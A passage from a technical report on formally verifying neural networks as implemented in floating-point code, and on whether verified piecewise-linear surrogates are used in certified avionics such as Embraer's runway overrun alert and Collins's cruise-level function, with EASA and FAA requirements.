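The first and last rows are the benchmark's counterexample. Between them the numerator grows by 2.9 millionths, but rounding makes the denominator grow by 3.8 millionths, so the quotient falls even though the exact function rises slightly.

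A drop of 0.00000006 will rarely affect a network's decision, but it matters for a verifier that assumes the function never decreases and computes its range from the two ends of an interval. On the interval from the first input to the last, that method would give a lower bound of 0.9375, which is greater than its upper bound of 0.93749994.

ReLU and hard tanh cannot fail in this way, because computing them involves no rounding. Surrogates with more pieces are nearly as safe. On a rising piece, the program multiplies the input by a positive slope and adds a constant. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a larger input on the same piece never gives a smaller output. The output could decrease only where two pieces meet, and an engineer can check those points individually.

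### Dependence on the mathematics library

The SoftSign program calls no mathematical function except the absolute value, so rounding alone causes the drop. With tanh, sigmoid and GELU, the same source code can also give different outputs on two systems, because these functions usually rely on C's mathematics library, `math.h`, and the C language does not specify the last digits of the library's results.

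Without the maths library's code, a software verifier may return no result or model a function with behaviour that the real one doesn't have. In NeuroCodeBench, 180 cases call mathematical functions. More than half of CBMC's false alarms came from the two categories that test activation functions and mathematical functions.

The researchers tried supplying the missing code from two open libraries: MUSL, and CORE-MATH, which aims for correctly rounded results. MUSL removed almost all the incorrect verdicts of CBMC and another tool, Pinaka, with little effect on their correct ones. But with MUSL, CPAChecker went from zero verdicts to 27 and PeSCo went from three to 37, and most of those were wrong. ESBMC solved fewer cases with either library, probably because it had more code to analyse.

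ReLU needs no library function, which makes the program's behaviour easier to specify but hasn't made whole networks much easier to verify. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the average tool solved 7% to 10% of the cases in each of the three purpose-built sets of ReLU networks, compared with 6% in the set with tanh and SoftSign. The sets differ in size and in the properties tested, so the comparison is rough.

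Some ReLU networks still need the library for other steps, such as a softmax layer, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. If the system only needs the highest-scoring class, the engineer can omit a final softmax, because it doesn't change which score is highest.

### Fixing the order of operations

Cordeiro and colleagues describe two acceptable ways to connect a proof with a program. One can verify the program itself, or verify the network and ensure that the guarantee extends to its implementation. Software verifiers have performed poorly, so the second approach is more practical for now. It starts with specifying the calculation more precisely.

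Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, divide such a specification into four levels:

1. The mathematical formulas.
2. The number formats, including what happens on overflow.
3. The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh.
4. The way the processor carries out those operations.

The third level fixes the order of the additions, so an interval verifier can follow the program's sums. The fourth level is necessary because two processors can still round differently. Many have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes $x\times y+z$ with one rounding instead of two. Some also keep intermediate results at higher precision until the compiled code stores them in memory. A proof about exact bits has to specify whether the program uses fused multiply-adds and what precision it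 keeps at each step.

Adding numbers in a fixed order slows the computation because it rules out some parallel ways of computing a long sum. Valot and colleagues call bit-for-bit replication costly, but give no figure for the slowdown. They propose allowing small differences instead. If a trained network's largest error is 0.55 and the requirement permits 1.0, the implementation may deviate from the network by up to about 0.44.

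Valot and colleagues tried this on two helicopter networks: a ReLU network that estimates loads on the aircraft, and an LSTM that estimates its weight. The strictest accuracy requirements allowed deviations of up to 0.015 and 0.008 respectively. Neither program deviated by more than 0.0000007 on the test data when run in single precision on an embedded PowerPC processor. The LSTM did as well as the ReLU network, which suggests that smooth activations need not add much error in practice. But these are measurements on 2,000 and 4,288 samples, and they leave a proof of the limit to future work.

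### Compilers with a proof

Compilation can change even carefully ordered C code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. It does not reorder floating-point calculations and uses a fused multiply-add only where the source code includes one, so it preserves the evaluation order that a rounding analysis relied on.

How much speed is lost by using CompCert depends on the alternative compiler and its settings. On 64-bit ARM processors, CompCert's code reaches about 90% of the performance of code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at its first optimisation level. Monniaux (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, compared a version of CompCert with extra optimisations to GCC at its second level on a small ARM processor. CompCert's code needed 10% more clock cycles on average, with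 results ranging from 23% fewer to 87% more.

Avionics developers may gain speed by switching to CompCert. According to *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, they commonly disable almost all compiler optimisations to make approval easier. On PowerPC and ARM, CompCert's code runs at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. For other users, CompCert's code can be too slow, as it was when developers adapted the verified operating-system kernel seL4 for the compiler.

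CompCert's proof starts from the C source, so it doesn't show that the source matches the network. The compiler would also preserve the drop in SoftSign. A tanh program usually calls a separately compiled library, which the proof doesn't cover. A ReLU program can avoid such calls, which is an advantage of a piecewise-linear surrogate. The proof also doesn't cover assembling or linking, and CompCert generates code only for ordinary processors, not graphics cards.

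### Code generators for aircraft

*ACETONE* addresses the earlier step by generating sequential C code from a detailed description of a trained feed-forward network. The code is meant to be traceable and easy to certify. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on its running time, which is needed to guarantee that a flight computer produces every answer on time. The claim that the code preserves the network's meaning is weaker than a compiler proof. The code implements the described operations, and its outputs match those of the training software to within numerical error.

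The original generator uses only one processor core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) distributes whole layers over several cores. The code inside each layer is unchanged, so this parallelism should preserve the order of the sums and therefore the rounding.

On the main test, an image network with parallel branches, four cores cut the calculated worst-case time by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion clock cycles. Two large layers before the branches took up most of the time, and the method could not divide them. In the part of the network with the branches, it saved 46%. The timing tool didn't support the intended ARM processor, so the calculation used a different one, but measurements on the intended processor also showed an overall gain of 8%.

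An engineer could combine these tools by using a rounding analysis to show that the C program stays within the margin of the surrogate's proof, then compiling the program with CompCert, which preserves its behaviour. The code generator would still need a proof, or someone would have to check its output against the network.

### Networks inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant can reduce the number of separate descriptions that have to match. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in Lean, a programming language that uses a small core program to check proofs. It offers two models of single-precision arithmetic. One is executable and reproduces the floating-point standard bit by bit, including infinities and invalid results. The other works with real numbers and rounds after each operation, which makes it easier to prove how rounding errors build up.

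The processor's fast arithmetic is distinct from both models. Lean passes ordinary floating-point operations to outside code, and *TorchLean* notes that Lean's checker cannot reason about them without extra assumptions. The paper therefore makes it an explicit condition that the fast program must match the model. Running the bit-by-bit model instead would avoid this condition, but imitating each operation in software is likely to be much slower than using the hardware.

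*FloatLib* (2026) presents verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean and cites new logical models of floating-point numbers in Lean 4.34.0. Such models could let Lean's checker directly check proofs about floating-point operations, but the engineer would still have to trust that the processor follows the models.

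## Whether verified substitutes are in service

A search of aviation company, regulator and news pages in early December 2026 found no certified product that runs a verified piecewise-linear surrogate of a smooth network. Such a product could exist without outsiders knowing, because the search was limited and announcements of approved systems give little detail about activation functions or proofs. The search also did not cover cars, factories, medical devices or neural components of computer systems, which research projects such as Ouroboros and whiRL have studied.

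A full example of a verified substitute in service would need a smooth original network, a proof about its piecewise-linear substitute, a product that runs the version the proof covers, and customers who use that product. Several aircraft systems meet some of these conditions.

### Networks that regulators have reviewed

The network closest to airline service is probably in Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System, which warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop on the remaining runway. In December 2025 Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for the system, meaning extra requirements for technology that existing rules don't cover. The system uses ordinary feed-forward networks whose weights stay fixed in service. Embraer chose them because they calculate quickly and need little memory. ANAC's announcement doesn't specify an activation function,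 and it doesn't mention a proof or an original that the networks replaced.

In July 2026 EASA approved Embraer's overrun alert for European operators of E2 airliners, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). During the final approach, the system keeps recalculating whether the runway is long enough, using the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capacity and the runway's condition. The article mentions algorithms but not neural networks, so it is an inference that this is the system ANAC had described. The inference is plausible because ANAC certified the E2 system first and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named overrun alerts as a likely first AI approval for EASA.

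The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace has a Recommended Cruise Level function that suggests altitudes to the pilot. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that a compact network replaces a computationally intensive algorithm in this function. The US regulator, the FAA, approved a means of compliance, which is an agreed way to show that the function meets the rules. Collins's evidence covered the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention neither a formal proof nor an aircraft that carries the function.

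Collins built this network to test the certification path itself, rather than to give pilots something new, according to Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). The test took more than a year of work with the FAA.

A third candidate, PilotEye, uses a network to recognise objects in camera images. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that PilotEye's developer, Daedalean, expected certification by early 2025. But Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in 2025, still expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of that year.

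### Proofs outside certified products

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025), also from Collins, describes a proof-based method for networks that approximate a function with few inputs. Engineers divide the input space into regions and use an approximate verifier to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data and divide the region further.

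A successful proof bounds the transfer gap between the network and a known function, which takes the place of the smooth original. This bound holds with certainty, whereas the usual statistical bound on a network's error holds only with a stated confidence. Clavière reports that Collins verified a network-based avionics function this way but doesn't name the function, so it may or may not be the cruise-level network.

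*IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and Collins Aerospace, describes an earlier project that investigated where formal methods could supply evidence for EASA's approval of machine learning. The project's test case was an estimate of how long a component will last, called its remaining useful life (Cofer, 2023). One aim was to propose formal methods as a future means of compliance for some of EASA's objectives. The project did not approve a product. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* is also research. It applied a verifier called Venus to two networks from Boeing, looking for conditions under which they operate safely and for counterexamples where they don't.

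Researchers have published networks to replace the original aircraft collision-avoidance logic, along with proofs about those networks, but the operational logic is still a table. Boniol and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu tables as certified and in operation, but Christensen and colleagues treat ACAS X, the wider family of systems, as a future replacement that current avionics cannot run. Part of the disagreement may be about hardware, because Christensen and colleagues compare the size of the tables with the memory of a flight management computer, and a separate collision-avoidance unit could have more memory.

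Neither paper describes a network version in service. Christensen and colleagues describe the open-source HCAS and VCAS as proofs of concept, and both fall short of the published standards. HCAS covers distances up to 56,000 feet, while the standard requires detection of head-on traffic at about 85,000. VCAS covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute, but its standard goes up to 10,000.

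### The deployment record

| System | Original it replaced | Formal proof | Does the proved version run? | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer's overrun alert | None named | None reported | No proof known | Approved for service in Europe, if EASA reviewed the same system | ANAC; Le Journal de l'Aviation for the status |
| Collins's cruise-level network | A slower algorithm | None reported | No proof known | FAA approved the means of compliance | Bezzecchi and colleagues |
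| Collins's unnamed avionics function | A function with few inputs | Bound on the network's error | Not stated | Conference talk | Clavière |
| PilotEye | None named | None reported | No proof known | Developer was seeking certification | Warwick |
| ForMuLA's component-life estimator | None named | Demonstration of formal methods | Not stated | Research project | Cofer |
| Two Boeing networks | None named | Analysis with Venus | Not stated | Research study | *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* |
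| ACAS Xu tables | None: the table is the original | No network to verify | Not applicable | In operation, or too large for current avionics | Boniol and colleagues; Christensen and colleagues for the second view |
| Early ACAS Xu networks | Lookup table | Some of ten properties | Only in research | Benchmark | Katz and colleagues |
| HCAS and VCAS networks with stored exceptions | Smaller lookup tables | Check of every table entry | Only in research | Proof of concept | Christensen and colleagues |
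| Balancing robot | Predictive controller | Stability of a linearised model | Yes, apart from rounding and compilation | Hardware trial | Detailleur and colleagues |
| Falcon and Llama with ReLU | Smooth network | None | No proof known | Research models | Mirzadeh and colleagues |

Only the language models in the last row had a smooth original, and their developers changed the activations for speed. The balancing robot is the closest match to the rest of the proposal, but it is a laboratory machine, and its original was an optimiser rather than a smooth network.

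Many piecewise-linear networks are presumably in service for reasons unrelated to proofs. Christensen and colleagues attribute ReLU's popularity to its simple computation and its behaviour in training. The search found no product whose makers chose a piecewise-linear network because they could prove something about it. Of the two companies whose reasons are public, Embraer wanted fast calculation and low memory use, and Collins wanted to test the certification path.

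### EASA's requirements for the running network

EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance for companies that seek early approval. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works with a person and may act under that person's oversight. The issue distinguishes training, which happens on the ground, from inference, which is the use of the finished network on the aircraft.

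Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise several objectives for moving from the trained network to the running one. LM-03 requires the applicant to identify the hardware and software used for training, and to qualify them if the safety case relies on them. LM-06 requires the applicant to document every transformation between the two networks and to demonstrate that none degrades the network's behaviour. If the applicant later changes the platform, it must analyse which objectives to reassess, because the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over.

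Replacing tanh with hard tanh after training would presumably count as a transformation under LM-06. The company would still have to compare the surrogate with the smooth original, although showing that performance has not dropped is easier than proving a bound on the transfer gap. Alternatively, it could refit the surrogate and present that as the trained network. The smooth original would then play no part in the approval, and LM-06 would apply to the conversion of the surrogate into C and machine code. The second route looks simpler but requires the training data and full documentation of how the company collected and used them.

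A proof could also help with other objectives. LM-04 requires a measurable bound on how well the network generalises to new inputs, and applicants usually combine tests with theoretical analysis to provide one. LM-10 and IMP-11 require verification against the network's requirements, LM-10 as part of learning assurance and IMP-11 as part of implementation. Christensen and colleagues argue that a network with stored exceptions satisfies all three by construction, because it gives the table's advice at every entry. For IMP-11, this argument works only if the exhaustive check used the program that will fly.

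EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions, to symbolic AI, and to Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The networks from which Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees were trained by reinforcement learning, so the guidance would now cover comparable controllers for aircraft.

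Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's first regulatory proposal is dated 10 November 2025, according to its conference paper (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

### The draft standard and the FAA

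The standard that papers often call AS6983 is now called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it together. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the working group's page at EUROCAE lists 31 December 2026. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming, and the December search found no published version.

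Under the draft, developers must ensure that the network will maintain its performance on the system's actual architecture before they turn it into ordinary software or hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers cannot verify how faithfully the implementation follows the trained network by checking components one at a time, so they have to assess this after integration.

The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on the development process and not enough on the deployed network. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

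- **Precision:** how closely the output matches the expected output in the modelling data.
- **Behaviour:** what the network does inside and outside its intended operating conditions.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error in use.
- **Confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes.
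- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

A proof about the surrogate could provide strong evidence about sensitivity and behaviour within a region, if the engineer also accounts for rounding and compilation. It would not provide the two statistical measures or show that the data are complete. The company would still need most of its test campaign, so the proof would add to its costs.

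### Explanations for the record

Aviation regulators currently accept networks mainly where a proof is least valuable. Aviation standards grade components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through level D, where the effects would be minor, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept machine learning only below level B, and the first version of the new standard covers only C and D. The FAA's trial with Collins was at level D, where the pilot can ignore bad advice, and the published account of the evidence mentions tests but no proof. A company therefore has little reason to pay for a proof at these levels, and a proof would not yet be enough to get a network approved at A or B.

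Certification costs also discourage companies from changing a smooth network that already has approval. Replacing it would require an impact analysis and probably new tests, and the proof might add to the cost. EASA expects companies to qualify any AI-based tool whose safety-related output is not independently checked. If regulators treat neural network verifiers similarly, a company would need either a qualified verifier or certificates that another program can check.

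Missing specifications partly explain how far verified substitutes have entered service. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a network's intended behaviour emerges from its training data, not from written requirements. Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi, uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy software: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. It is hard to write a formula that describes every image containing an obstacle. But this explanation does not apply to a network that replaces an algorithm or a table, because the original is a precise specification. Collins's proof of an error bound shows that engineers can use such a specification.

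Network size is a fairly weak explanation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of formal verification at a few thousand neurons, but the winning tool in the 2026 verification competition proved properties of the competition's largest image classifier, which was far beyond that limit. The Collins and Embraer networks are also small. Size is a better explanation for language models and for camera-based systems, whose networks have many more inputs.

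A company that expects to need a proof can train a ReLU network from the start, as the collision-avoidance researchers did, so surrogates are needed mainly for smooth networks that somebody else has already trained. This explains why verified surrogates are rare, but not why verified networks of any kind are hard to find in products.

The restriction to levels C and D seems to be the best explanation for the wider absence of verified networks. If so, they should become more common once regulators accept machine learning at levels A and B. Surrogates of smooth networks could still be rare, because developers of new systems would have good reason to choose ReLU before training.
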